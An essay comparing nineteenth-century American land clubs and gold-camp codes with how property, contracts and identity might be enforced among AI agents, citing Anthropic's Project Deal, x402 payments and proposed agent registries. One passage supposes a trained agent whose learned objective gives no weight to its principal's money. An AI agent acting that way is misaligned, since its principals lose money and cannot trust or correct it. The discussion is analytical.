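# Frontier law, private order and the enforcement of property and contracts among AI agents

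## Enforcement without a state, and why AI agents raise the question again

Under private order, people make and enforce the rules they live by, directly or through bodies they choose, without a state. Settlers, miners and ranchers on the nineteenth-century American frontier often lived this way, as did many medieval merchants. Historians and economists still disagree about how well such rules protected property and agreements, and for whom. The disagreement matters again because companies now sell AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and act over many steps, including paying, buying and agreeing to terms, with little human direction. An agent acts for a person or organisation, called its principal.

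In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic ran a small market in which agents built on its Claude models traded the belongings of 69 employees. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes one sale. An employee named Shy was selling nineteen ping-pong balls. An agent for a colleague, Mikaela, offered $3, and Shy's agent accepted. The agents bargained without consulting anyone, so neither employee approved the sale. Shy then brought the balls to the office. The agents closed 186 deals in the same run, for a total of just over $4,000.

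If Shy had kept the ping-pong balls, Mikaela would not have sued over $3, but she had other protection. The two were colleagues and would meet again. Their employer, Anthropic, had also promised participants that the exchanges would go ahead, and it kept the accounts, adding each person's sales to a $100 gift card and subtracting the purchases. Two agents acting for strangers in different countries have no shared employer or workplace to take the place of a court.

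Anthropic also writes in its account that legal frameworks for such dealings "simply don't exist yet", which seems too strong as a statement about law. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) treats the terms between two organisations' agents, and who bears a loss, as matters of contract. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) gives the hypothetical case of an agent that has paid for market data, received nothing, and files suit or demands a refund. (Whether an agent could be a party to a suit is a separate and unsettled question.) The harder problem is practical, since a right to sue is unlikely to deter a breach if the suit costs more than the loss.

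### Property, contract and enforcement

Property is a bundle of rights. *De Facto and De Jure Property Rights* (Alston, Harris and Mueller, 2010) lists five: the rights to use a thing, exclude others from it, draw income from it, sell it and bequeath it. The paper calls these rights de jure when a recognised government defines them, and de facto when a claimant or group of claimants does. A contract is an exchange of promises, or of a promise for a payment, that both sides mean to be binding. Enforcement is whatever leaves a party worse off for breaking a rule or promise than for keeping it. Court judgments, beatings and the loss of future customers can all do this.

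Enforcement also differs by who carries it out:

- **The victim:** a settler finds an intruder on his land and drives him off.
- **The group:** the members of a land club refuse to trade with a man who has taken a member's claim.
- **A third party:** a sheriff evicts the intruder, or a gunman does it for pay.

The gunman shows that third-party enforcement need not come from a state. Alston and colleagues also point out that whoever defines a right need not enforce it. A club may decide who owns which plot and leave each member to guard his own. A government may grant title to land and then not defend it, which they consider a common source of violence.

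### Why promises separated in time are fragile

A small game shows what enforcement has to achieve. Two traders, A and B, agree to an exchange, and each can honor the agreement or cheat. Each cell lists A's gain first and B's second.

| | B is honest | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **A is honest** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **A cheats** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If B is honest, A gets 2 by cheating and 1 by performing. If B cheats, A gets 0 by cheating and −1 by performing. A gets one unit more by cheating in either case, and the same is true for B. So two traders who each consider only their own gain will both cheat and get 0, although each would have gotten 1 if both had been honest.

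The difficulty is plainer when the buyer pays today and the seller delivers next week. Once the seller has the money, he gets 1 by delivering and 2 by keeping the money without delivering. A buyer who foresees this expects to lose 1 by paying, so he doesn't trade. The seller may promise to deliver, and may even mean it, but the promise gives the buyer no reason to believe him. The loss is a trade that never happens, so there is no crime for anyone to see.

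A cheat always gains 1 more than an honest trader, so any penalty above 1 removes the advantage. If the penalty is imposed only some of the time, its size multiplied by the probability of its being imposed must exceed 1. A penalty of 3, for example, works if it is imposed on more than one cheat in three. Somebody also has to bear the cost of imposing it. A cheated buyer ends up with −1 instead of the 1 that honest dealing would have brought, and so can recover at most 2. No sensible buyer spends 3 to recover 2, and a seller who knows this can ignore the threat.

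### Two readings of the American frontier

Alston and colleagues define the frontier as land so far from the central government that enforcing property rights there is at first prohibitively expensive. Many people still went there and made claims and bargains. What protected those claims and bargains, to the extent that they were secure?

The economists Terry Anderson and P. J. Hill gave an optimistic answer in a 1979 essay, now available from Mises Daily as *The Not So Wild, Wild West*. They compared the West between 1830 and 1900 with predictions from David Friedman's *The Machinery of Freedom*, which describes a society where no government holds a monopoly on force. Friedman expected private agencies to protect property, to find fighting a costly way to settle disputes, and to turn to arbitration. Anderson and Hill found support for these predictions in four kinds of association. Land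 clubs registered and defended settlers' claims to public land they did not yet own. Cattlemen's associations hired detectives against rustlers. Mining camps adopted codes at mass meetings and tried cases before the assembled miners. Wagon trains wrote constitutions for the journey beyond the reach of United States law.

In Anderson and Hill's examples, some enforcement needed little force. Members of one land club pledged not to "neighbor" or trade with anyone who ignored settlers' claims. When the Boone County Company, a party of eight travellers, split into groups of five and three, the groups disputed a $75 claim. Each side chose one outsider, those two chose a third, and the three decided that the smaller group owed nothing. Anderson and Hill concluded that competition among such bodies supplied law and order effectively, and that the West was mostly orderly.

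Morriss (2005), in *Hayek & Cowboys*, went further and called customary law of this kind an effective and complete substitute for law from the state. His opening example is Denver in 1860, where four legal systems operated side by side and accepted one another's rulings. The example does not fully support his claim, because one of the four was the government of Kansas and the description comes from a single newspaperman, J. H. Beadle. Anderson and Hill quote the same passage from Beadle, so the two works are not independent evidence on this point.

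Anderson and Hill were more guarded than their title. They wrote that government was "always lurking in the background", so no private body worked wholly apart from it. They reported a feud in Shelby County, Texas, in which a vigilance committee (a self-appointed body that punished suspected criminals) became as lawless as the gang it had formed to suppress. Eighteen people died before President Sam Houston of the Republic of Texas sent in the militia in 1844. They also confined their study to the white population, so peace among the people dividing up the land is no evidence that those who had held it before were secure. They attributed the long wars with Native Americans to the lack of a Schelling point, the economist Thomas Schelling's idea of a solution that people converge on because it stands out to all of them. Miners who had grown up with similar ideas of property could use "I was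 here first" as one.

Critics answer that frontier bodies were insecure, served insiders and relied on the state they supposedly replaced. Alston and colleagues' comparison of frontiers in Australia, Brazil and the United States supports much of this criticism, although they did not write it to refute Anderson and Hill. Groups form clubs most easily when they are small, live close together and share norms. As newcomers with different means arrive, agreements among the first claimants may no longer hold, and those claimants petition the government for formal title. Clubs exist partly to keep newcomers out, and their members have what the study calls a "home court" advantage, which can include control of local government. Officials may enforce a club's claims because they belong to it, or in return for votes, campaign contributions or bribes.

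On this view, the worst trouble comes when a distant government gives legal title to someone other than the person in possession and then fails to enforce that title. In all three countries, the move from de facto to legal rights brought conflict or the threat of it. Yet the same study finds that the early arrangements in Australia and the United States were fairly peaceful. The two readings are therefore closer on the first years of settlement than they seem. They differ on what happened once land grew scarce and on whose losses to count.

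### From merchants and settlers to software

*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, September 2025), a chapter for a handbook on the economics of advanced AI, applies the history of private order to AI agents. It starts from a point economists usually take for granted, that voluntary trade depends on property law, contract law and agency law (the rules on when one party's acts bind another), especially when the trade is separated in time or conducted through a representative. Private bodies fill some of the gaps by keeping records of past conduct or by forming clubs that can exclude people, and they were important in medieval commerce, before the regulatory state existed. But people built these institutions for people, and Hadfield and Koh conclude that AI agents will need digital institutions to structure their transactions and judge their disputes.

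Human enforcement methods may not be enough for AI agents, partly because agents lack the registered identity on which courts and credit agencies rely. Training also produces agents that pursue goals effectively, but developers cannot be sure which goals they have acquired. This matters for the payoff table because a penalty of more than 1 deters a trader who wants to avoid losing 1, but may not deter an agent whose learned objective gives no weight to its principal's money. The principal may discover this only after paying the penalty.

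Hadfield and Koh also note, however, that agents might condition their behaviour on one another's source code, which human traders cannot do. Suppose each side submits a program that is honest if the other program is identical to it and cheats otherwise. Two such programs both perform, and each side gets 1. If one side switches to a cheating program, the other side's program cheats too and the switcher gets 0, so neither side gains by switching. The two sides can therefore cooperate in a single encounter without a court, club or reputation. This result depends on each program being able to read the other and know what it will do, and Hadfield and Koh stress how opaque present agents are. Their chapter is a survey with a list of open questions, and it does not test any institution.

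### What agents can buy, sign and pay for

Ordinary consumers now have agents that shop. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* (2 December 2026) describes an assistant called a dot that notices a recently bought television on sale for $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that dots can also sign in to websites with stored passwords and use a feature called Wallet to complete purchases the user approves. OpenAI has opened dots to a cheaper subscription tier in competition with Meta's agent, Muse (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). Mastercard's Agent Pay lets agents pay retailers and parking tickets. *AI agents are shopping like never before* (Roberts, 2026) describes a Mastercard demonstration in which a snack maker gives her agent $400 to build and run an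 advertising campaign, and the agent buys the images, music, script and advertising space.

Software developers often drop the approval step. They load a digital wallet with stablecoins, tokens that track the dollar, and the agent spends them on computing power, fresh data or help from a more capable model as it works. Much of this spending runs on x402, an open payment protocol that the cryptocurrency company Coinbase introduced in 2025. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how a payment works. The agent requests a paid resource from a website, which replies with a "Payment Required" code and its terms. The agent then signs an authorisation for the transfer, and an intermediary called a facilitator submits it to a blockchain, a shared public ledger, and pays the processing fee.

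AI agents pay for things without asking anyone, but the economy in which they do so may still be very small. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the analytics firm Chainalysis counted more than 138 million x402 payments on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase incubated, by the third quarter of 2026, up from about 1,500 in mid-2025. Over 87% of the payments were for less than 10 cents. A count of payments is a poor measure of trade, because one operator can pay itself at almost no cost. Ling and colleagues examined 136.7 million payments on Base, worth $44.1 million, over 280 days to June 2026. They classed 21% as fictitious, meaning that the money went to the same wallet or round a closed loop, and another 64% as internal to groups of linked wallets. They could trace only $187,861 to services they could name, but many recipients remain unidentified, so independent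 trade could have been as high as $20.3 million.

Frontier settlers often lived too far from a court to use one, and an agent that has spent 8 cents on bad data is in a similar position because any legal remedy would cost more than it lost. EconoTimes' *AWS Adds Agent Spending Caps* (2026) points out that the payment system, x402, does not confirm that the seller delivered anything. Amazon's cloud service lets developers set a budget and a time limit for each payment session, and it checks every proposed payment against the budget before signing. This protects a principal from an agent that overspends, but not from a seller who takes the 8 cents and sends back worthless data, since that payment is within the budget.

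## Recording and defending claims: land clubs and registries for AI agents

In the 1830s thousands of settlers in Iowa built cabins and planted crops on land that belonged to the United States. They became known as squatters, and in law they were trespassers. *Squatter Constitutions*, an essay that greatly admires them, explains that white citizens could not lawfully settle in the territory until the government had ended the Native nations' right of occupation by formal agreement, and they could not mark off and farm land that government surveyors had not yet measured. More than 10,000 settlers were already living in Iowa in 1836, when the surveys began, and the government held no land sales there until 1838.

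An act of 1807 allowed the president to remove squatters by force. Troops evicted some, in Iowa and elsewhere, but evictions seem to have been rare, according to Ilia Murtazashvili's *The Distributive Politics of Squatters' Rights* (2013). A squatter had more to fear from private rivals. Another settler might move onto his plot, and he had no title to show a court. The government would also eventually auction the plot, and anyone could bid for it.

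The auction put the squatter's labour at risk as well as his home. The government's minimum price was $1.25 an acre, or $200 for 160 acres. Suppose the bare land was worth $250 to a rival, and the squatter's cabin, fences and ploughing had added $300. The rival would bid up to $550. The squatter would have to bid more than that to keep the farm, and so pay the government for his own work.

Squatters thought they were entitled to be protected against intruders, to sell their claims, and to buy the land at $1.25 an acre no matter what they had built on it (Gates 1968, *History of Public Land Law Development*). They formed land clubs, also called claim clubs or claim associations, to secure these rights for one another.

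### The Johnson County association

The best-known club began in Johnson County, Iowa, on March 9, 1839. The area had been a hunting ground of the Sauk and Fox peoples until a treaty of 1837, and by May 1838 the sheriff counted 237 squatters there. The following winter a new law placed the territorial capital in the county, and the squatters expected speculators to follow. According to Battell's *In Defense of Claims* (1939), nearly every settler attended the founding meeting, and the club's constitution bears 282 signatures, including that of Robert Lucas, the governor of the territory. The club's first president was the county sheriff, S. C. Trowbridge, so an intruder could hardly expect the sheriff's help against the members, even though they had no title under federal law.

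The members' *Constitution and Laws for the Government of the Citizens of Johnson County* set out how to make a claim. A claimant first staked the boundary or cut marks into trees along it, so that others could follow the line. He put his initials on a tree or stake at each corner. William Harris's claim ran a mile south from an oak, half a mile west, a mile north to a bur oak and half a mile east to where it began, enclosing 320 acres. No one could hold more than 480 acres by making claims, and the members barred themselves from amending that limit.

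The claimant then had ten days to give the club's recorder a signed description. He also had to state on his honour that nobody had claimed the land before, or that the earlier claimant had forfeited it. The recorder charged 25 cents to note the time of arrival and copy the claim into the club's book. Inspecting the book cost 12½ cents.

The club recorded sales in the same book. If a man sold one claim to two buyers, the club preferred whichever deed reached the recorder first. Buyers therefore had good reason to record at once, and later buyers could rely on the book. A buyer who refused to pay lost the claim to the seller. This solved the problem of promises performed at different times, because the buyer could not keep both his money and the land. Buyers had to declare that they were not purchasing to evade the 480-acre limit, but a man could still get around it by buying one claim and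 making another of his own.

Disputes went to seven elected judges, also called adjustors. Five of them made a court, and a decision by any three was final. Witnesses testified under oath. The court could require both sides to deposit money for its costs, and it could rule against a party who refused. It also heard disputes between members and outsiders, although outsiders could not vote for the judges.

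Any white male over eighteen could join by signing the rules, but women and people who were not white could not. Only claim holders could vote for officers, so a newcomer who arrived after others had taken the good land could join and still have no say.

Two elected marshals carried out the court's decisions, and they could call on as many members as they needed. Within months they did so against a man named Crawford, who had moved onto a claim north of Iowa City that belonged to a member, William Sturgis. On November 7 about sixty men marched to Crawford's new cabin and asked him to leave. Sturgis offered to pay him for the work he had done. Crawford refused, and the men climbed the corners of the house and took it apart in fifteen minutes, leaving him on the empty site with an axe in his hand. He rebuilt and moved his family in. When the members marched out again, he gave in and reached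 an agreement with Sturgis. Battell adds that Crawford later tried to establish his claim in court and failed.

The club's records show only one other punishment, the whipping of Charles Berryhill for claim jumping, which here meant taking land that a member had already claimed. Two uses of force in four years might mean that the threat of force was usually enough, or that the club did not record every case. Battell wrote for the club's hundredth anniversary and was sure it had been a blessing, so his account is unlikely to include complaints against it.

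Sixty men gave up a morning and risked being shot to defend a plot that belonged to one of them. Each would have been better off staying home while the others went. *The Distributive Politics of Squatters' Rights* treats solving this free-rider problem as a club's main function. Written rules told members in advance which claims they had to defend and gave them some assurance that the others would turn out too. Clubs also relied on marshals, who had the power to summon members.

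In July 1842 the members adopted a less risky method. They pledged, in the way Anderson and Hill described, to boycott anyone who refused to respect settlers' claims. In a boycott each member loses one customer, while the person boycotted loses the trade of all his neighbours at once, and nobody risks being shot. But a boycott can only work on someone who needs his neighbours and intends to stay, and there is no record that the club ever had to use one.

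### Silence at the auction

None of this gave the members title. To get it, they had to buy the land from the government without bidding against one another or letting anyone else bid. When the government announced a sale at Dubuque for August 3, 1840, the club elected one man, with an assistant, to bid for everybody in two townships. They stood on the platform beside the crier, who had a map with the claimants' names on it. Cyrus Sanders, a member, recalled that the crier worked through the map in eighty-acre pieces, striking his hammer at each tract with a name on it and giving the name to the clerk. The claimants stood silently in a half-circle in front of the platform. The crier finished both townships in less than thirty minutes. Two full townships contain 576 such pieces, so he can have spent only about three seconds on each.

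Congress had made such arrangements a crime in 1830. Two land officers read the act aloud before the Burlington sale, one of the first in Iowa, and a witness reported that the settlers smiled. One of the officers, General Ver Planck Van Antwerp, had to deal with another land club eighteen years later. Gates found that claimants at Burlington who could pay got their tracts for $1.25 an acre. Bidders competed for eleven tracts that no settler had claimed, and the price went as high as $2.86, a difference of about $258 on 160 acres. Eleven tracts are too few to measure what the clubs saved their members, but early settlers generally took the better land, so their tracts might have sold for even more in open bidding.

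The silence was backed by a threat of violence. In northern Illinois in 1835, squatters agreed that a speculator who bid on a settler's farm would be "knocked down & dragged out of the office". They would share the cost of any fine. They counted on a local jury to rule that they had acted in self-defence, and if that failed, they were ready to shoot.

This could be both theft from the public and protection for a man's own work. In the invented example above, a squatter who pays $200 for a farm worth $550 keeps the $300 of value he added, which few people would grudge him, but he also keeps $50 of value in the bare land that he did nothing to create. The defence of the clubs is strongest where members had built and ploughed, and weak where they had done almost nothing on their land, because there was little labour to protect.

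### Fort Dodge

Most members of the Fort Dodge club, in north-central Iowa, seem to have been of that kind. The club operated from July 1854 to June 1856, before the government had put the surrounding land up for sale. The Preemption Act already gave a squatter the first right to buy 160 acres, but only if he lived on the land. The club let each member claim 320 acres without living there. Its register lists 255 members and more than 83,000 acres, so the average member had claimed about the maximum.

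Swierenga's *The Fort Dodge Claim Club, 1855-1856* reports from the club's register that 58 members sold all or part of their claims before the government sale, and usually registered new ones without delay. At least eight claims changed hands between two and four times in 23 months. Local land agents filed claims for people who lived elsewhere, which Johnson County's rules had forbidden members to do. One agent, E. W. Hulbert, filed for six people. By April 1856 the practice had annoyed other members enough that they resolved to strike out absent claimants unless they appeared in person by June 15. When the land office opened, only 68 of the 255 claimants bought any of the land they had claimed.

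The 187 who did not buy may include men who sold their claims to someone who then farmed them, and honest settlers who could not raise $1.25 an acre. At Burlington, lenders had offered squatters money at fifty per cent interest. Still, it is hard to believe that most of the 187 had meant to farm 320 acres each.

A newcomer could see miles of empty land and be told that all of it was taken. Charles Richards, a lawyer who came to Fort Dodge in 1856, described two who settled anyway. J. H. Busey and S. J. Carr arrived that spring with their families and livestock and asked Richards about the law. He told them that they had every right to settle on vacant land, but that it would be dangerous. They built cabins on two quarter-sections across the river from the town. When Carr tried to file for his land under the Preemption Act, the club's attorney, John Duncombe, opposed him at a hearing before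 the two federal land officers, one of whom was Van Antwerp. The officers accepted both men's filings.

The club then ordered the two to leave. On the appointed day nearly all the members marched across the river, and Richards thought that no more than twenty men stayed behind in the town. Carr and his wife were standing in their doorway with guns. Carr told the club's committee that he would shoot the first man to come inside his fence, then refused to say more. The committee reported that he meant it, so the crowd went to Busey's cabin instead, surrounded it, and kept him talking until they were close enough to seize him. They tarred and feathered him, whipped him, wrecked some of his improvements and threw his belongings off the land, but they did not go back to Carr.

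Two people with guns had stopped a club of more than two hundred. The members could have overrun the cabin, but the first over the fence risked being shot. The claims in dispute belonged to other men, and most of the crowd had little at stake beyond a chance of profit. Many members disapproved of what they had seen and resigned.

Richards took the case to a grand jury, which indicted four men, including Duncombe. A court in another county convicted them, and the judge imposed a nominal fine. Richards says this ended the club. The coming land sale would soon have made it unnecessary anyway, but the prosecution evidently had some effect, because members who meant to live on their claims now hurried to move onto them. Richards was Carr's lawyer and wrote from memory forty years later, so the details may be unreliable. The editor who had asked him for the account did not print it, and Swierenga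 suspects this was because it clashed too badly with the accepted view of the clubs as frontier democracy.

### Settlers or speculators

That accepted view owed much to the historian Benjamin Shambaugh, who published the Johnson County records in the 1890s. He estimated that more than a hundred clubs had operated in territorial Iowa, and he saw them as the beginnings of local self-government. *Squatter Constitutions* agrees, and credits the clubs with giving all genuine settlers security, limiting how much land anyone could hold, and providing proper courts.

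In 1958 another historian, Allan Bogue, checked the story against the land records. Three club registers had survived, from Fort Dodge, Johnson County and Poweshiek County, and Bogue looked up each member's land purchases and sales in the county books. According to Swierenga, he found that members claimed more than the 160 acres federal law allowed, traded claims freely and seldom completed their purchases when the land office opened. Clubs sometimes gathered to stop farmers from filing on vacant land that a speculator had claimed. Bogue concluded that speculators often used clubs to make latecomers pay.

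Johnson County was one of Bogue's three cases, so its careful constitution doesn't prove that members followed its spirit. Bogue also found evidence of only 26 clubs in all of Iowa. This does not quite refute Shambaugh's figure of a hundred, because a club that met a few times and kept no papers would leave no trace. In the chapter *Cash Sales, 1820-1840*, Gates counts at least 18 clubs by 1841, mostly from newspapers in the Burlington area, and thinks there were probably many more further north. The number of clubs matters less than what they did, and the evidence of what they did comes from three registers.

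Gates also doubts that anyone could have separated settlers from speculators. Many settlers, perhaps most, claimed two or three quarter-sections and hoped to sell the surplus to later arrivals. The clubs themselves had no objection to absentee investors. If Gates is right, Shambaugh and Bogue were describing the same people, who wanted both a farm and a profit on the land next to it.

Murtazashvili (2013), in *The Political Economy of the American Frontier*, takes a more favourable view of the clubs as governments. He argues that when the first few squatters reached a district, a simple norm of first possession was enough, because everyone knew that ignoring it meant a fight. As numbers grew, this was no longer enough, and squatters designed organisations with officers, courts and the force to back them. These recorded, traded and defended claims about as completely as a state would have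 done. He criticises the clubs on different grounds from Bogue. They kept land prices down when a weak federal government badly needed the revenue, and he calls them "rent-seeking organizations by design", meaning that they existed to capture value that would otherwise have gone to the public.

Bogue counts latecomers as the losers, and Murtazashvili counts the Treasury. Neither calculation includes Native nations, who had lost the most. Murtazashvili considers them in a later paper, *Property rights, selective enforcement, and the destruction of wealth on Indian lands*. The federal government regularly ended up recognising the claims of squatters who had broken its laws, while it forced Native nations onto reservations and gave their property no comparable protection.

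### What a register does

*The origins of private property rights* (Murtazashvili and Murtazashvili, 2015) offers four tests for any system of property, public or private: whether it is clear who holds what, whether holders can sell, whether they can keep others out, and whether they can expect their rights to last. Murtazashvili and Murtazashvili applied the tests in rural Afghanistan and found that customary village bodies did better than the state. The tests also fit Iowa well.

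A club's book recorded who held what, so the adjustors could settle a boundary dispute by comparing two recorded dates instead of weighing one man's memory against another's. The book also made claims saleable. *Claim Associations*, an encyclopedia entry, says that settlers could trade claims before the government had issued a patent, its formal grant of title. Public law helped the clubs here too. Gates notes that Iowa in 1839 made such transfers as binding as if the seller had owned the land outright.

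A land club needed men as well as a record book to keep others off its members' claims. The men used the book to see whose claim to support, and sixty people cannot easily act together if they disagree about whose land it is. A claim lasted only until the auction, unless the club could control the bidding and make the claim permanent.

The Fort Dodge register did well on the first two tests, since it was clear who had claimed what and claims sold briskly. The four tests don't measure whether anyone was using the land or whether a person outside the club could still get some. Recording a claim cost far less than farming it, so members recorded all they could. Every extra entry made the register a worse guide to who lived where and gave members another reason to frighten people like Busey.

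A register also settles disputes only among people who accept it. Murtazashvili reads the fighting in Kansas in the 1850s as partly a struggle between rival pro-slavery and anti-slavery claim clubs in the same territory. Each side had its own records and no reason to honour the other's.

### What a registry of AI agents would have to settle

The recorder in Johnson County probably knew most of his claimants by sight. Two AI agents that meet online have no comparable way to identify each other. Hadfield and Koh point out that human identity is also partly a legal construction, which became necessary once people traded with strangers. The Qin dynasty imposed surnames in the fourth century BCE so that it could tax its subjects. In ancient Athens only a registered citizen could own land or ask a court to enforce a contract. A modern firm must register with a state before it can sue or be sued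 there, which makes other firms more willing to sign contracts with it. In September 2025 AI agents had no such system. Hadfield and Koh cite Chan and co-authors on this gap in what they call agent infrastructure, roughly the shared systems that let others identify an agent and deal with it.

A registry would first have to decide what counts as one agent. A settler had one body and one name, but an AI agent consists of a trained model, any further training, and instructions that are usually hidden from outsiders. Companies can adjust the models they use, and anyone can alter an open model. Many firms can also run copies of the same agent. If the registry lists models, a single entry will cover agents on opposite sides of the same bargain. If it lists every running copy, some entries will be out of date within minutes. The most useful unit is probably a particular model with particular instructions,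 acting for a particular principal. If the principal rewrites those instructions, the entry no longer describes the same agent, so the registry would also need to record alterations, as the clubs recorded deeds.

A blockchain records every payment and the order in which payments occurred, so it keeps track of transfers better than the recorder did. But a digital wallet doesn't establish identity, because the ledger shows which wallet paid which without showing who controls them. One operator can appear to be many, as Ling and colleagues found when they traced payments between linked wallets.

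A limit on each participant's share, such as the 480-acre limit, made sense when one person could not easily pose as several. At Fort Dodge, it took a land agent with a list of absent clients to get round it. A principal, however, can create a thousand software agents in an afternoon. Computer scientists call the use of many false identities to gain influence or resources a Sybil attack. A registry that rationed anything, such as places in a queue or names in a directory, would therefore have to count principals rather than agents. It would probably also need something like the June 15 deadline to clear out unused entries.

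Someone must also be responsible for what the agent does, and Hadfield and Koh consider two arrangements for this. Under one, every agent that enters a contract must be registered to an identified person or organisation, who is legally accountable for all its actions. The other party to the contract then knows whom to sue. But courts rarely hold people liable for what they could not have foreseen or prevented, and the law of agency generally binds a principal only to acts within the authority that the agent had or appeared to have. Suppose a principal tells an agent to go and make a million dollars, and the agent signs a ten-year lease on a warehouse. It is unclear from the instruction whether the agent had authority to sign. A registry could reduce the problem by publishing each agent's limits, such as a maximum spend of $500 and no contracts lasting more than a month. A landlord could then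 check the entry before signing, much as a buyer in Johnson County could pay 12½ cents to see the book.

The alternative is to make the agent a legal person, as the law did with corporations, so that others could sue it in its own name. The agent would then need to own and control assets that a court or some digital equivalent could seize. A $5,000 judgment against an agent that holds $50 is worth $50, and a principal who can set up such an agent cheaply has reason to give it no more than that. Legal personhood therefore protects the other party only if the registry also shows what the agent holds or requires a minimum deposit. The adjustors in Johnson County could ask both parties for money before hearing a case, presumably for a similar reason.

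Ownership of agents will change too. If one company sells another an agent, along with its wallet and unfinished contracts, the other parties to those contracts need to know who is now responsible for them. The clubs' rule that the first recorded deed prevails would settle who owns an agent that was sold twice, but a registry would need another rule to decide whether the old principal remains liable for promises made before the sale.

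Finally, whoever keeps the register can decide who gets in. Hadfield and Koh expect that governments may want to license agents for work in areas such as law and finance, and that agents may have to use only approved platforms. They leave open whether public or private bodies should do the licensing. If established traders ran the registry, they would have the same temptation as the members at Fort Dodge, who wrote the rules, kept the book and gained from every newcomer they turned away. Carr at least could go to the federal land office, which accepted his filing over the objection of the club's attorney.

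## Sharing out a contested resource: mining-camp codes

The Iowa squatters wanted farms they could keep, but a gold miner in California usually wanted a piece of ground only until he had taken out the gold or found little there. From 1849 miners held meetings and wrote codes for these short-lived claims. Under a typical code a man could hold a small claim as long as he worked it. If he stopped for more than a few days, somebody else could take it over. Miners called this jumping a claim, and it was often lawful in the gold camps, although Charles Berryhill had been whipped for it in Johnson County.

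### From no claims to written codes

James Marshall discovered gold at John Sutter's sawmill on January 24, 1848, nine days before a peace treaty made California part of the United States. Little law applied there, according to the economist John Umbeck (1977, *The California Gold Rush*). The gold lay on public land, so the miners were trespassers. On February 12 the military governor, Colonel Richard Mason, abolished the Mexican rules for acquiring mining rights and put nothing in their place. Congress passed no mining law that mattered in California until 1866.

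Mason had no law to apply and could hardly have enforced one. A soldier earned $7 a month, while by autumn 1848 a miner averaged about $20 a day. The army in California shrank from about 1,059 men in April 1847 to about 660 during 1848, partly because Mason discharged some at the end of the war and partly because others deserted for the mines. Sutter had no more success as a private owner. He and Marshall asked the miners near the mill for up to half their gold, then a third, and gave up after a party from Oregon refused to pay.

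In some of the richest places nobody had a claim. In October 1848 Walter Colton saw a man strike gold while digging a hole for a tent pole, and about forty others at once began digging around him, as the legal historian Andrea McDowell recounts in a chapter of Cole and Ostrom's *Property in Land and Other Resources* (2012). A former miner recalled that in his first days nobody much minded a neighbour digging close by, as long as the neighbour left room to swing a pick.

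Elsewhere, custom already protected a miner's right to his hole. In the summer of 1848 Robert Petch and his partner opened a hole, took out $398 in gold and sold the hole for $150, all in one day. By 1849 miners generally accepted that tools left in a hole meant the owner was coming back. McDowell compares the tools to a coat that a café customer leaves on his chair while he buys another coffee. The coat keeps his seat, but someone will move it if he stays away too long and the café is crowded.

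As more miners arrived, their diggings began to meet. Umbeck quotes a forty-niner on how one camp of about fifty men organised itself. Two miners whose holes had come close together quarrelled over the size of their claims. After a few days of talk, friends of one of them invited the whole camp to a meeting. The miners elected a chairman, declared a district three miles long and two miles wide, and fixed the size of claims within it.

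The code of Jackass Gulch, from about the same time, was typical. A man could hold one claim, up to 100 feet square, by occupying it, and could hold others if he bought them and two disinterested people certified the sale. A jury of five settled disputes. Miners needed water to wash the gold out of the dirt, so during the dry months a man could keep his claim by renewing a notice on it every ten days. Once the water came, he lost the claim if he was away for five days, unless he was sick or had another reasonable excuse.

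The economists Karen Clay and Gavin Wright later assembled codes from 147 mining districts, about 30% of the total. They presented their argument in a working paper, *Order Without Law?* (Clay and Wright, 2004), and returned to it in a chapter of *Property in Land and Other Resources*. In the chapter, they tallied the provisions of the 52 codes that miners wrote between 1850 and 1852.

| Provision | Codes with it, out of 52 |
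|---|---|
| Limit on the size of a claim | 52 |
| Limit on the number of claims held by occupation | 47 |
| Requirement to work the claim | 42 |
| A recorder | 42 |
| Permission to sell or transfer | 36 |
| Procedure for disputes | 24 |
| Excuses for not working | 8 |
| Definition of abandonment | 4 |
| Rights to water | 3 |

Most camps made a man work his claim or lose it, but very few wrote down when he had abandoned it, which could leave unclear whether a miner with a fever was still working his claim. Clay and Wright think everybody knew the general customs and a code only added to them, so a gap in the text need not mean there was no rule. Even so, they report endless disputes over what counted as work and which reasons excused a man from it.

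### Would a fight have given the same result?

Umbeck first explained the codes by the cost of crowding. Suppose that ten men in a ravine each find $10 worth of gold a day, that twenty men each find only $6, and that anyone can earn $6 a day elsewhere. If nobody can keep others out, men keep arriving until there are twenty, who together find $120 a day. If ten of them worked elsewhere instead, the twenty would make $160, with $100 from the ravine and $60 from other work, so crowding wastes $40 a day. Miners will agree on exclusive claims when this waste exceeds the cost of negotiating and guarding them.

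The timing fits the theory. In 1848 a miner who felt crowded could move upstream, but in 1849 nearly 40,000 people landed at San Francisco, and miners began to measure out claims with tape. The theory explains why miners would want claims of some kind, but not why the claims were equal and small, or why a miner had to keep working his.

Umbeck's later theory, which Kimbrough (2011) summarises in *Invasion, Self-Defense and Third-Party Enforcement*, gave force a larger role. Miners, he argued, avoided fighting by agreeing to the division that fighting would have produced. For example, suppose two miners, A and B, have eight plots to divide. To either man, a first plot is worth $8, a second $7, and so on down to $1 for an eighth, because one man can dig only so much. Each earns $1 an hour by mining, and each hour one man spends fighting cancels an hour of fighting by the other.

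If A holds five plots and B holds three, B would fight for up to five hours to gain a fourth plot, which is worth $5 to him. A would fight for only four hours to keep his fifth, which is worth $4, so B gets the plot. When each man holds four, neither attacks, because a fifth plot is worth $4 to the attacker and the fourth is worth $5 to the defender. Both men can work this out beforehand, so they agree in writing to four plots each and spend the day digging. If B fought twice as well, so that one hour of his fighting matched two of A's, B would end up with five plots and A with three. Equal claims therefore suit men who fight about equally well.

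On this view, a majority vote takes the place of a battle and avoids the losses of fighting. Umbeck found that miners used majority voting to make every one of nearly 200 codes. His best evidence comes from a river bar where the first arrivals had taken large claims. Latecomers soon outnumbered them, called a meeting and voted to cut the claims to forty feet. A miner who was there wrote that the owners were "powerless to resist".

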